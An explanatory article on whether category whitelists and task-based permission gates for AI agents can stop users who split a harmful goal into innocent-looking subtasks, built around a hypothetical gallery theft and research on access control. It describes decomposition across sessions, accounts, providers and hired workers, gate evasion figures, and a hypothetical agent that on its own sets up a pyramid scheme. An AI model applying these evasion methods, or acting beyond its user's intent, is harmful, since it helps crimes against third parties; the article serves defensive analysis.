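# Can category whitelists stop harmful goals split into innocent-looking subtasks for AI agents?

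## What a category whitelist is, and what it means to split a goal

A category whitelist is a list of the types of task an AI agent may take on. A travel company might approve "search for flights", "book a hotel" and "answer a question about a booking", and its AI agent would turn down a request to write software or wire money. The component that compares each request with the list is called the gate. Security engineers have used such lists for decades, with good reason, mostly to control programs and files. A problem arises when someone with a harmful aim requests only tasks on the list.

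### AI agents and tool calls

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as sending messages, running code or hiring people. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a similar definition and adds that such systems act with "a degree of autonomy".

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a language model running in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is an instruction to another program, such as to search a mailbox, open a page or charge a card. The program's output is added to the conversation, and the loop repeats. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to find mentions of an event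 in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. This one request leads to a search, some retrieval and a write to storage. Because the user names the task and the model picks the steps, a check can be placed before the task, before each tool call, or both.

### Whitelists and blacklists

NIST, the US standards agency, describes whitelisting in its glossary as a policy of "default deny all or allow by exception". A blacklist works the other way round: everything goes through unless it appears on the list. The entry for NIST's *blacklist* speaks of things that someone has already tied to malicious activity, such as email addresses or applications. (A newer entry from NIST prefers "blocklist".)

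A whitelist refuses a request that nobody anticipated, while a blacklist allows it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) argues for basing access on permission rather than exclusion, an idea it credits to a suggestion by E. Glaser ten years earlier. Designers of a large system will consider some objects badly or not at all, so refusing by default is safer for those objects. Mistakes in a whitelist are also easier to notice, because they tend to block something that should be allowed, whereas mistakes in a blacklist tend to allow something that should be refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The drawback of a whitelist is the false block, the refusal of an honest request.

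Saltzer and Schroeder's argument carries over well to AI agents, because nobody can list every harmful thing a person might ask for. Pramod and colleagues argue that every safety policy is incomplete, since harmful aims can't all be known in advance. But Saltzer and Schroeder's argument is about requests that nobody considered. When someone splits a harmful goal well, every request belongs to a type that the designers considered and approved.

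### Tools, actions and tasks

Whitelists are one way to apply a broader rule called least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adapts the rule to AI agents by tying permissions to the current task and adjusting them as the task changes.

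Christodorescu and colleagues show how narrow an agent's permissions can get. Suppose a programmer uses GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and tells an AI agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it should have access to nothing else on the site. If the programmer then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should have different permissions.

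Real deployments are often much looser. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a user signs in to a code-hosting service with one broad access token, and the AI agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. The paper also cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 AI agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time.

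A list can sort three different things, and discussions of whitelisting often run them together.

- **Tools.** The AI agent may use the web browser and the calendar but has no access to the payment system.
- **Actions.** The AI agent may use the payment system, but only for sums under a limit or for named recipients. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates the question of whether a step needs a tool at all from the question of what goes into the call: the recipient, the amount, the file path.
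- **Tasks.** The AI agent may take on "buy office supplies" and may not take on "trade shares".

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an early AI agent that worked through a web browser, distinguishes tasks from actions using the example of buying shoes. Buying the shoes is the task, while searching for them, going to the checkout and completing the purchase are actions. OpenAI set rules at both levels. The model was to refuse some tasks, such as buying or selling stocks, and to ask the user before certain actions, such as sending an email.

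A category whitelist sorts tasks. In many designs the task then settles the rest. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (2025) writes this down for task-based access control, a scheme in which permissions follow from the task and last only as long as the task does. For a task $t$, the permissions are

$$\Pi = \{(s, x) : s \in \tau_{\text{tools}}(t),\ x \in \tau_{\text{trans}}(t, s)\}$$

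Here $\tau_{\text{tools}}(t)$ is the set of tools that the task needs, and $\tau_{\text{trans}}(t, s)$ is the set of operations, such as reading or writing, that the task needs on tool $s$. For "rent a van", the operations might be reading and writing on a hire company's booking page and charging a card once. The formula's only inputs are the task and the tool, so the result does not depend on why the user wants the van or on the user's earlier requests.

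That second omission makes the check stateless, meaning that it judges only the current request. A stateful monitor also takes earlier requests into account. Pramod and colleagues describe monitors by which part of the record they read, when they give a judgment, and how they score suspicion. Some of the monitors they compare read only the AI agent's current message, while others read the whole conversation so far. A company can still run a stateful monitor alongside a plain category whitelist.

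### Honest users and dishonest users

Much of the security writing on AI agents assumes an honest user whose agent goes wrong. The usual cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page and the agent follows it as though the user had written it. The model itself may also pursue something the user never wanted. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes organisations turning to least privilege to address the security risks of AI agents. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) built and tested a gate that grants permissions task by task, with a compromised or misaligned agent as the adversary.

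The other threat is a dishonest user, who wants the harm and gives the AI agent its tasks. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, a study of AI agents that operate phones, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether an agent should refuse a harmful goal from its own user (misuse) and whether it can resist an instruction from outside (prompt injection). OpenAI's card similarly describes separate safeguards for a harmful user, a mistaken model and a hostile website.

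The two threats call for different defences because the stated task is a useful check on the AI agent's behaviour only when the user is honest. If an honest user asked for a summary and the agent starts emailing files to a stranger, the mismatch is a warning sign, and a gate that never granted access to email stops the leak even if nobody notices it. When the user is dishonest, there is no mismatch, because the adversary wrote the task and the agent follows it, using only the permissions that the task requires.

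Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that least privilege primarily limits the damage from "an accident or error". They also wrote that the biggest complication of a shared computer system is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. A whitelist's success against hijacked AI agents is therefore weak evidence that it will stop misuse by the agents' own users.

An AI agent could also divide up a crime on its own, for an innocent user. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make lots of money and comes back to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme, with hired people doing the physical work. The subject here is instead the dishonest user, who splits up a harmful goal deliberately.

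### Five errands and a theft

Suppose someone wants to steal paintings from an art gallery with help from an AI agent restricted by a category whitelist. Asking directly for this would fail at once, so the thief makes five other requests instead.

| Job | Task type it fits | An honest reason for the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph the loading bay | Local photography | A haulier wants to know whether a lorry will fit |
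| Rent a van | Vehicle hire | A family is moving house |
| Buy packing crates | Shopping for supplies | A sculptor is shipping work to a buyer |
| Order work uniforms | Shopping for clothing | A cleaning firm has taken on staff |
| Book a gallery visit | Tickets and leisure | A tourist has a free afternoon |

All five jobs are lawful, and a general-purpose assistant that refused to hire vans or book museum tickets would lose customers. Only the photograph might make a careful person pause, and delivery workers look at loading bays all the time. A gate that checks task types passes all five jobs, and so would a blacklist, since an entry for "theft" matches none of them. Every job also satisfies least privilege. For example, the AI agent that rents the van has access to a hire company's site and a payment card, and it needs both.

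None of the five jobs is the theft itself. The planner (whoever knows the whole goal and hands out the pieces) still has to get into the building and carry the paintings out. The planner never asks the AI agent to do that, so the one job that fits no approved type never reaches the whitelist check.

A harmful goal divided in this way is a split goal, and each of its parts is a piece. Research papers call the technique decomposition. Pramod and colleagues define it formally: a user turns a harmful aim $h$ into requests $q_1, \ldots, q_k$ such that

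$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i$$

This means that the requests can accomplish the aim together, but no single request can. The gallery example fits this definition slightly loosely, because the five jobs prepare the theft and leave the last step to the thief. Krook's own example similarly divides a terrorist attack into five errands. He points out that every errand is legal and concludes that a person who received only one would not know of the plan.

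The formula leaves out how a piece looks, which matters to a defender. A request for the night guards' rota could not accomplish a theft alone either, but it would arouse suspicion. A good split needs pieces that seem harmless to whoever checks them, and that depends on what the checker can read. To confirm that its pieces passed as harmless, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) ran them through safety classifiers without the parent task or the neighbouring pieces. A stateless gate also checks each piece without that context.

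The pieces can also be identical. Sun and colleagues point to acts that look harmless individually but do harm in bulk. Reporting someone's post once is a normal use of the service, but a thousand reports from the same planner can silence a person who has broken no rule.

### Four ways to spread the pieces

The thief also has to decide where to send the five jobs, and the choice determines who could ever put them back together.

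The simplest approach is to spread the requests over time within one session, with the van on Monday, the crates on Wednesday and the tickets a week later. The service then has every request in one record under one name. A stateful monitor could use that record, but a stateless check doesn't.

Spreading the subtasks over several accounts splits up the record of them. Krook mentions users who rely on "multiple AI accounts pursuing convergent activities", hide behind proxies, or use openly available models that require no account. Memory helps here only if the service can tell that the accounts belong to the same user.

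A user can go further by spreading the subtasks over AI models from different companies. Krook describes a hypothetical scheme that uses a Claude agent, a ChatGPT agent and a DeepSeek agent at once. He raises it as a problem of blame, since no single developer is clearly responsible, but it is just as much a problem of detection. Even a company that kept a record of everything and linked every account perfectly would see only the subtasks sent to its own models.

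Finally, the planner can divide the pieces among hired people. For example, an AI agent can pay someone to photograph the loading bay from the street. Krook describes RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents post jobs for people. One post from February 2026 sought someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at a club in Barcelona. Krook treats the site as a prototype, and some users have called it a scam, but the jobs it lists include taking a photograph. Ordinary freelance platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork would also work. A worker is any person or AI agent that carries out a piece, and one who knows nothing of the plan may be what criminal law calls an innocent agent.

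A planner can combine all four. Krook compares the result to a terrorist organisation built from isolated cells, each with its own instructions and little or no knowledge of the others.

### The question

A category whitelist is a list of approved task types, enforced by a gate that lets an AI agent act only on tasks of those types. A dishonest user may try to get past the gate by splitting a harmful goal into pieces that each fit an approved type. The whitelist alone stops the goal only if there is a necessary step, one that every way of reaching the goal must include, and that step both has to pass through the gate and falls outside the list. Otherwise, protection depends on whether somebody can connect the pieces in time, and on criminal law, under which the planner can be held liable afterwards even if the workers who carried out the pieces knew nothing of the goal.

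## How a gate by task type works, and what it stops

The best argument for gating by task type is that an AI agent can't misuse access it never received. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) makes this argument by comparing gating with monitoring. An attacker can get past a monitor by finding one phrasing it misses, whereas a gate that has withheld the access doesn't need to detect the attack. The protection also shouldn't weaken as models improve, because the agent's intelligence matters little as long as the agent can't steal a password from somewhere else.

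Most companies grant access by role instead. An accountant gets access to every system an accountant might need, because reissuing passwords for each task would take too much time. An AI agent's work arrives as text, which a program can match to a set of permissions in milliseconds. Noyan concludes that an AI agent is easier to govern than an employee in this one respect.

### From a sentence to a set of permissions

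*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* traces task-based access control to work by Thomas and Sandhu in 1997. Its formal definition starts from four sets: agents $A$, tasks $T$, tools $S_{\text{tool}}$ and operations $S_{\text{trans}}$. The formula for the permissions $\Pi$ in the previous section rests on two functions between them:

$$\tau_{\text{tools}}: T \to 2^{S_{\text{tool}}} \qquad \tau_{\text{trans}}: T \times S_{\text{tool}} \to 2^{S_{\text{trans}}}$$

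The notation $2^S$ means the set of all subsets of $S$, so a task can map to any selection of tools, and each of those tools to any selection of operations.

In a running system, the steps are roughly these:

1. A request arrives as text, such as "Hire a van for Saturday."
2. An authorisation service assigns the request to a task type, here "vehicle hire". If no type fits, a category whitelist refuses the request.
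3. The service looks up the tools and operations for that type.
4. A second service issues a token, which is a short-lived, signed record of those permissions.
5. A checkpoint in front of each tool inspects the token and blocks any call that the token doesn't cover.
6. The task ends and the token expires.

The formal definition starts at step 3. Its functions take a member of $T$, an entry in a catalogue. Users type sentences, so step 2 has to convert what they type into a catalogue entry, and a mistake there carries through to everything that follows.

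In older systems, step 2 is a lookup in a fixed database, and a task that nobody entered in advance gets no permissions. A category whitelist is meant to refuse such tasks, but the same paper treats the refusal as a defect, since AI agents keep producing new tasks, and replaces the lookup with a language model that writes a policy on the spot. The model also works out a risk score for the task, for example by taking the highest score of any tool involved, and estimates its own uncertainty. If either number is too high, a human security officer decides. In a worked example, isolating a hacked database involves a firewall change with a risk of 9.5 out of 10, above the threshold of 8.0, so the task goes to a human. Posting a daily count of sales leads scores 3.0 and proceeds without human review. The paper has no measurements of how often the model gets this right.

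### A gate with three layers

Noyan does have measurements, from an imaginary software company called TechCorp with six departments. A language model wrote 600 requests that employees might send to an AI agent, without seeing the list of permissions. A model then labelled each request with the fewest of 15 permissions it needed. These permissions include reading the company database, running code and sending email outside the company, and a typical task needs two to four of them. One reviewer independently relabelled 60 requests and agreed closely with the model (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.917). The same person then settled the disagreements, so the labels depend quite heavily on one person's judgement.

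The first layer of the gate is a role limit, a fixed list of permissions for each department that no task can exceed. This list was hard to write. In the first version, 46 requests needed permissions outside their department's limit, and Noyan found that the limit was usually at fault. For instance, three departments that routinely receive outside email had no permission to read it. Revising the policy and regenerating the requests cut the number to 3.

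The second layer is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It uses the task description and the department to assign a confidence score to each of the 15 permissions. Riskier permissions require a higher score. An Engineering agent asked to summarise a page on the company wiki gets permission to read the wiki and nothing else, although its role allows twelve other tools. The agent can't communicate with the classifier to request more permissions. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Training took about fourteen minutes on one graphics chip, so a company could retrain the classifier whenever its policy changed.

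The third layer bans combinations of permissions. An AI agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out is an easy target for prompt injection, because it can send the data to the attacker. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Three rules prevent it. An agent that can read the database may not make web requests or send email outside the company, and one that can read uploaded files may not make web requests. The two database rules exempt departments whose written duties require both permissions.

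A permission gets through only if the role limit allows it, the classifier predicts it and no ban removes it.

To measure the benefit, Noyan gave each of the 15 permissions a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. The weights add up to 31, which is the exposure when an AI agent has every permission. The share of exposure that a gate removes is the total weight of the permissions it takes away, divided by 31 and averaged over the test tasks. The drawback is measured separately, as the share of tasks that lost at least one permission they needed.

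| Gate | Exposure closed | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role limit alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limit and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23% |

Compared with an AI agent that holds all 15 permissions, gating by role removes 27.9% of access and gating by task removes 84.4%. This gap is the strongest evidence for gating by task over gating by role. Few tasks need more than a fraction of what the role allows, and the classifier removes most of the rest. Noyan regards the role limit as the realistic starting point, and measured from there, the classifier still removes 78.3% of the remaining access.

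The exposure figure counts the removal of a needed permission as a gain, a flaw Noyan acknowledges. A gate that refused everything would score 100%. The extra 0.2 points from adding the role limit to the classifier came entirely from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

### The price in honest work

Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that a gate fit for real use should deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the types of permission. No setting met both conditions. The recommended setting had a precision of 0.915 but denied a needed permission in 21% of tasks. Because the test set had only 100 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%, but that whole range is above the 10% limit.

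Changing the thresholds reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. The strictest setting raised precision to 0.941 but denied a needed permission in 27% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model given only six examples, tended to grant too much instead. At its usual setting, it denied a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one in 42%, compared with 23% for the trained classifier at the same thresholds. Using a fixed list instead of the classifier for decisions about outside email was the only change that improved every measure. It raised precision to 0.940 and reduced the share of tasks denied a needed permission to 18%.

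A denial doesn't always make a task fail, since the system can ask the user to approve the missing permission. But a company where a fifth of all tasks stall or need approval would soon feel pressure to loosen the gate. Noyan recommends the classifier for companies that want to log suspicious requests without blocking them.

The banned combinations added nothing when the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan therefore also tested the bans with the classifier bypassed, so that an AI agent received everything its department's role limit allowed except what the bans removed.

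| Department | Weight of the role limit, before and after the bans | Reduction | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 to 23 | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| Data and Analytics | 22 to 19 | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |
| Security | 26 to 23 | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22.2%) |
| Customer Success, Finance, Legal | no change | 0% | none |

This is a poor trade-off for Data and Analytics, which loses almost a third of its legitimate work for a 13.6% cut in exposure. The loss is this large because the bans apply to what an AI agent could do, whether or not it does it. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never use both halves of the forbidden pair but fail because the department holds both. A ban that took effect only when an AI agent tried to use the second half would avoid nearly all of this loss, but it would require tracking earlier steps, and Noyan hasn't tested one.

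### Why matching a task to its permissions goes wrong

A better classifier would make fewer errors, but some would remain because a task often has no single correct type.

A request states a goal but few of its limits. Someone who writes "summarize and send the report" hasn't specified which documents the AI agent may open, who may receive the result or when the permission should end. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the usual access tokens don't record these things either. For example, a token may permit an agent to read files without recording what task the files are for.

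The permissions a task needs also depend on how the AI agent does it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a report that an agent can prepare in two ways. It can process approved records locally, or it can fetch a larger set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. Each permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan even though the task doesn't require it. Zhou and Zhang propose choosing the plan and the permissions together, by looking for a plan $p$ that would do the job well enough and whose required permissions $A(p)$ fit within the set $G$ already granted, $A(p) \subseteq G$.

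A task may have more than one minimal set of sufficient permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their online services. About 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office products, had several minimal sets, each allowing different operations, compared with 3.2% of tasks for Google. Ranking the sets by risk often doesn't settle which one to choose. For example, Microsoft's own scale gives the same risk level to one permission that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses that a program can call) and another that reaches 355.

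The access a task needs can also grow partway through. An AI agent investigating a fault may start with the fault report, then find that it has to read the source code and run some of it. Noyan's classifier receives only the opening request, so it can grant too little access for the agent to finish the task, or grant broad access to anything that sounds open-ended, which brings the agent's permissions back towards the role limit.

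The remaining problem is coarse categories. Permission to read the database covers both a harmless price list and customers' private details, and this permission accounted for 34% of the risk that remained because the classifier granted too much. Noyan argues that a better classifier wouldn't help much here and that the permission itself needs splitting by how sensitive the data is. The same applies to a category whitelist, where a type as broad as "shopping for supplies" is easy to assign correctly but gives the gate very little information.

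Commercial gates make mistakes as well. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites figures for the automatic approval mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which uses a classifier to judge individual actions. In Anthropic's test on 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. Outside testers found a miss rate as high as 81% in their stress test, and 36.8% of actions never reached the classifier. These figures are for single actions, not types of task, but they show how much a gate's performance can depend on who designs the test.

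One response is to train the AI agent itself to use only the authority that each task needs. When Tu and Tu did this with a small model, the share of test runs in which it finished the job without overstepping rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. But the training made no measurable difference on an outside benchmark with its standard instructions, and Tu and Tu recommend using it alongside gates. Another response is to limit what the language model decides. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) have a model draft short-lived permissions for the current task, and a program with fixed rules checks them before anything takes effect.

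### Two designs without task types

Two other systems from 2026 don't sort tasks into types. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead. It represents a calendar, for example, as a tree of years, months and days, and a permission pairs a branch with an action, such as reading June 2026. When an AI agent calls a tool, the application's own code lists the permissions that the call requires, and the system blocks the call unless the user's granted permissions cover all of them. For AI agents that work through a browser, the system hides the forbidden parts of the page. Any part that nobody has mapped stays visible, whereas a whitelist would hide it by default.

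Sharma and Grossman tested the system on a game of tic-tac-toe and on booking a flight. With permission to read June in the calendar, the AI agent could not open July or add an event in June. It could not book a particular flight, or read the credit card to pay for it, until the user granted each permission. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests by hand to show that the blocks work, so there are no error rates to compare with Noyan's. Permissions last until the user removes them, and permission to change one meeting also lets the agent delete another on the same day.

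Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, check each tool call against the user's request. A language model answers five multiple-choice questions about the call:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Is the action risky?
- Does this tool serve the goal?
- Do the details of the call, such as the recipient, fit the request?

Nine fixed rules then turn the answers into a verdict. Suppose Alice wants to refund Bob $1,500, and Eve has planted an instruction in the transaction history for the AI agent to pay her instead. Sending money serves Alice's goal, but Eve as the recipient doesn't fit Alice's request, so the rules block the payment to Eve and allow the one to Bob. A gate that checked only the task type "payments" would allow both.

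Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attacks of this kind. With Qwen3-235B, the gate cut the share that succeeded from 26.49% to zero. It also cut the share of users' tasks that the AI agent completed from 62.37% to 50.13%, which was still better than two rival defences at about 42%. Most of the loss came from open-ended work. Completion dropped from 45% to 9% on shopping tasks and from 61% to 15% on everyday errands, the kinds of job that people would most like to hand to a general assistant.

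The verdicts were also inconsistent. When Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 calls 20 times, only 42% of the calls got the same verdict every time. The figure was 32% when a language model gave the verdict directly.

### When the task-giver is dishonest

In all of these tests, the user is honest. Noyan's 600 requests are all legitimate. Ma and colleagues assume a harmless request that the attacker cannot change. Sharma and Grossman assume that whoever grants the permissions grants the right ones. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), on AI agents that run high-performance computers, has the same limit. It addresses the "hijacked authorized agent", which issues permitted commands under a valid account, and proposes testing whether the AI agent has departed from the task it was given.

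The gallery thief's AI agent never departs from its task, so a more accurate gate gives it more exactly the permissions it needs to hire the thief's van. Noyan's figures show this. The classifier left about 4.9 of the 31 points of exposure in place for the average task, and only 0.53 of those came from permissions that the task didn't need. The remaining exposure is a small risk if the AI agent is hijacked, but it includes the tools that a dishonest user wants.

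The five questions in MetaPermit would also let the thief's call through. The thief is asking for an action, the goal of hiring a van is clear, the booking tool serves it, and the dates and address fit the request. One of the nine rules allows any call that is clear, necessary and consistent with the request, even if the action is risky. Ma and colleagues also fed the system 95 malicious calls directly, along with text designed to sway its answers. It blocked them all because they didn't match what the user had asked for, but the thief's call would match.

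Asking the user for approval won't stop the thief either, since the thief will approve anything that helps. Approval prompts may not stop much even when the user is honest. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's finding that people accepted about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

Noyan plans to test the gate on hostile task descriptions, which trick the classifier into granting too many permissions. Noyan acknowledges this weakness, writing that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". But a split goal doesn't need to trick the classifier, because each subtask can describe its own job truthfully and receive exactly the permissions that job calls for.

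The role limit and the banned combinations hold up better because neither depends on the user's words. So for a dishonest employee, the 27.9% that the role limit closes is more relevant than the 84.4%. The employee can still eventually use every permission in the role by asking for one task after another. The bans apply only to permissions held within a single task, so they don't stop a combination split across two tasks unless another component tracks earlier steps or follows the data. A member of the public using a general-purpose assistant belongs to no department, so the nearest thing to a role limit is the service's whole list of approved types.

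How much a category whitelist hinders a dishonest user thus depends mainly on how narrow it is. An AI agent that may only buy office supplies could get the thief crates and perhaps uniforms, but it would refuse to hire the van, book the visit or photograph the loading bay, however the thief described those jobs. The thief would have to use other services for them, which would take more time and effort, but each service would then see less of the plan and be less likely to recognise it.

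## How permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

A category whitelist judges each request by its type, but a split goal does its harm through the combination. This mismatch is the main argument against relying on such a list alone. Let $\ell(q)$ be the type that the gate assigns to a request $q$, and let $W$ be the set of approved types. A plan made of requests $q_1, \ldots, q_k$ gets through whenever

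$$\ell(q_i) \in W \quad \text{for every } i$$

This test checks the type of each request, not how the requests fit together. When the gallery thief and a family moving house each ask for a van, both requests have the type "vehicle hire", so the gate must allow both or block both.

A gate that labels every request correctly will pass all five errands every time. "Vehicle hire" is the right label for the thief's request, and "local photography" is the right label for pictures of a loading bay. A less accurate gate might refuse one of the errands by accident.

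Narrowing the approved types, for example from "vehicle hire" to "hire a van to move house", would not stop the thief, because nothing in a van booking distinguishes a house move from a theft. The gate would have to take the customer's word for it, so honest customers would have to explain why they want the van, and the thief would still get one by claiming to be moving house.

Spera (2026) formalizes the argument in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The formal model consists of a set of abilities and a set of rules. Under each rule, anyone who has all the abilities in one group also gains those in another. The closure of a set of abilities $A$, written $\text{cl}(A)$, is everything someone starting with $A$ can reach by applying the rules until they add nothing new. If $F$ is the set of forbidden results, then $A$ is safe when $\text{cl}(A)$ contains nothing from $F$.

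Three abilities and one rule are enough to break the hope that safe parts make a safe whole. Let the rule be that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give the forbidden result $f$. Then

$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

Two abilities can each be safe alone but unsafe together. This can happen only when some rule has at least two conditions that must all be met. If every rule had a single condition, anything reachable from the combined set would already be reachable from one of its parts, so checking each part separately would be enough.

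Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. In newer measurements, 42.6% of 900 recorded runs of AI agents working with several tools contained a step that needed two or more earlier results jointly. The runs came from public collections of ordinary tasks, so combining steps is a normal part of useful work, and a defender can't treat it alone as a warning sign.

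### The step that every plan needs

A list can still stop a split goal if the planner needs something that is available only through the gate. Let $A$ be the steps that the list allows, and let $E$ be the steps that the planner can get elsewhere, whether in person, from another company or from hired help. A plan $P$ is a set of steps that reaches the goal. The planner succeeds if at least one plan satisfies

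$$P \subseteq A \cup E$$

A whitelist stops a harmful goal when every plan for reaching it includes a step that the list doesn't permit and that can't be obtained elsewhere. In the simplest case, all the plans need the same blocked step. The blocked step can also differ between plans, so that one fails because the agent can't make a payment and another because it can't get a password.

Spera's model leads to the same condition. It defines a minimal unsafe set as a set of abilities that together can reach a forbidden result, but can't if any one is missing. A group of AI agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled abilities include such a set. For a split goal, the group also includes the planner, so the pool includes everything the planner can do or buy. An operator that examines only its own AI agent leaves out $E$, which may be most of the plan.

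Checking a group against a complete list of minimal unsafe sets is simple, but the list can be very long. If a forbidden result takes ten ingredients, and either of two abilities can supply each one, there are at least $2^{10}$, or 1,024, minimal unsafe sets. For crimes in the physical world, the bigger obstacle is knowing what to put on the list. An engineer can write down which software tools feed into which others, but nobody has a catalogue of everything that could be combined with a van to make a theft possible.

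The gallery plan fails the test at every step:

| What the thief wants | What the thief does if the list leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Pictures of the loading bay | Walks past with a phone |
| A van | Books one on the hire company's own site |
| Packing crates | Buys them in a shop |
| Work uniforms | Buys them in a shop, or manages without |
| A look around the gallery | Pays at the door |
| The paintings out of the building | Carries them out, as planned from the start |

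The theft requires removing the paintings, which no sensible whitelist would approve, but that step never goes through the whitelist check. The other five steps do, and the thief can get each of them elsewhere.

A whitelist that stops an agent from doing the subtasks deters some planners, even if they could still do every subtask elsewhere. Running five errands in person takes longer than typing five requests, and some planners would give up.

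Other harmful goals do require one particular step. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an AI agent to fix a bug in a company's private code. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, which is a proposed change for others to review. It may not merge the change into the main code or put it into the live product. OpenAI is worried about hostile instructions hidden in the code, but the same limit applies when the developer is dishonest. Suppose the developer wants a hidden way into the live product and splits the work into six small changes that each look like routine maintenance. The agent will write all six, but none can reach the live product without being merged. If the developer can't merge code personally and nobody else will merge it without a review, the changes remain proposals until someone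 reviews them.

The decision then rests with the reviewer, who could also err by judging each change alone, as the gate does. But the reviewer has an advantage over any defender in the gallery case, because the pieces must come together in one program, which the company owns and can read in full before release. The van, crates and ticket never come together anywhere a defender controls.

A whitelist is therefore most useful when it controls the only access to something the operator owns, such as a company's bank account, customer records or live software. It helps least when the target belongs to someone else and anyone can buy the services needed for each step.

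Even blocking a necessary step protects only if the refusal holds every time, so accuracy matters here in a way it didn't for the van. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that if a monitor correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63.4%. A fixed restriction is safer than a classifier for such a step, because an AI agent whose access token can't merge code can't merge it however the request is worded.

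One very broad type can also let an agent do things that the rest of the list leaves out. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study AI agents that can write and run programs. They prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether such an agent will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one, and they conclude that whitelists, like other guardrails, can give only imperfect safety. If memory, running time and the size of values are limited, an algorithm can decide this, but doing so can take an impractical amount of computing. These worst-case results are about general-purpose computing, so they matter for a list that includes "run code" but not for a narrow type such as a form for hiring vans. A script can send a message or fetch a file even if the list has no type for either, unless the environment that runs the script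 prevents it. Anyone applying the necessary-step test therefore has to count everything that an approved type makes possible, even if its name suggests something narrower.

### The price of a tighter list

Removing a type from the whitelist never gives the planner a new route. In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set is safe. But removal helps only when it cuts off the last source of something the planner needs. Suppose a service arranges 10,000 van hires a month and one is for a theft. If the service removes "vehicle hire" from its whitelist, it turns away 9,999 honest customers, and the thief goes directly to the hire company.

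An operator might prefer to keep allowing the type and refuse only some of the requests. Suppose the gate blocks each job independently with probability $b$, and the thief needs all five jobs. All five pass with probability $(1-b)^5$. If the thief can retry each blocked job once, a job fails only when the gate blocks it twice, so the probability rises to $(1-b^2)^5$.

| Block rate per job | Thief gets all five | Thief gets all five with one retry each | Honest customer gets both of two jobs, no retries |
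|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90.4% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 59.0% | 95.1% | 81.0% |
| 20% | 32.8% | 81.5% | 64.0% |
| 36.9% | 10.0% | 48.1% | 39.8% |
| 60.7% | 0.9% | 10.0% | 15.4% |

If the thief can't retry, the gate must block 36.9% of requests ($1 - 0.1^{1/5}$) to stop 90% of plans. The thief's requests are the same as honest ones, so the gate also refuses 36.9% of honest customers' requests for the same jobs. A family that needs a van and some crates would get both only about two times in five. If the thief can retry each refused request once, the required block rate rises to 60.7%.

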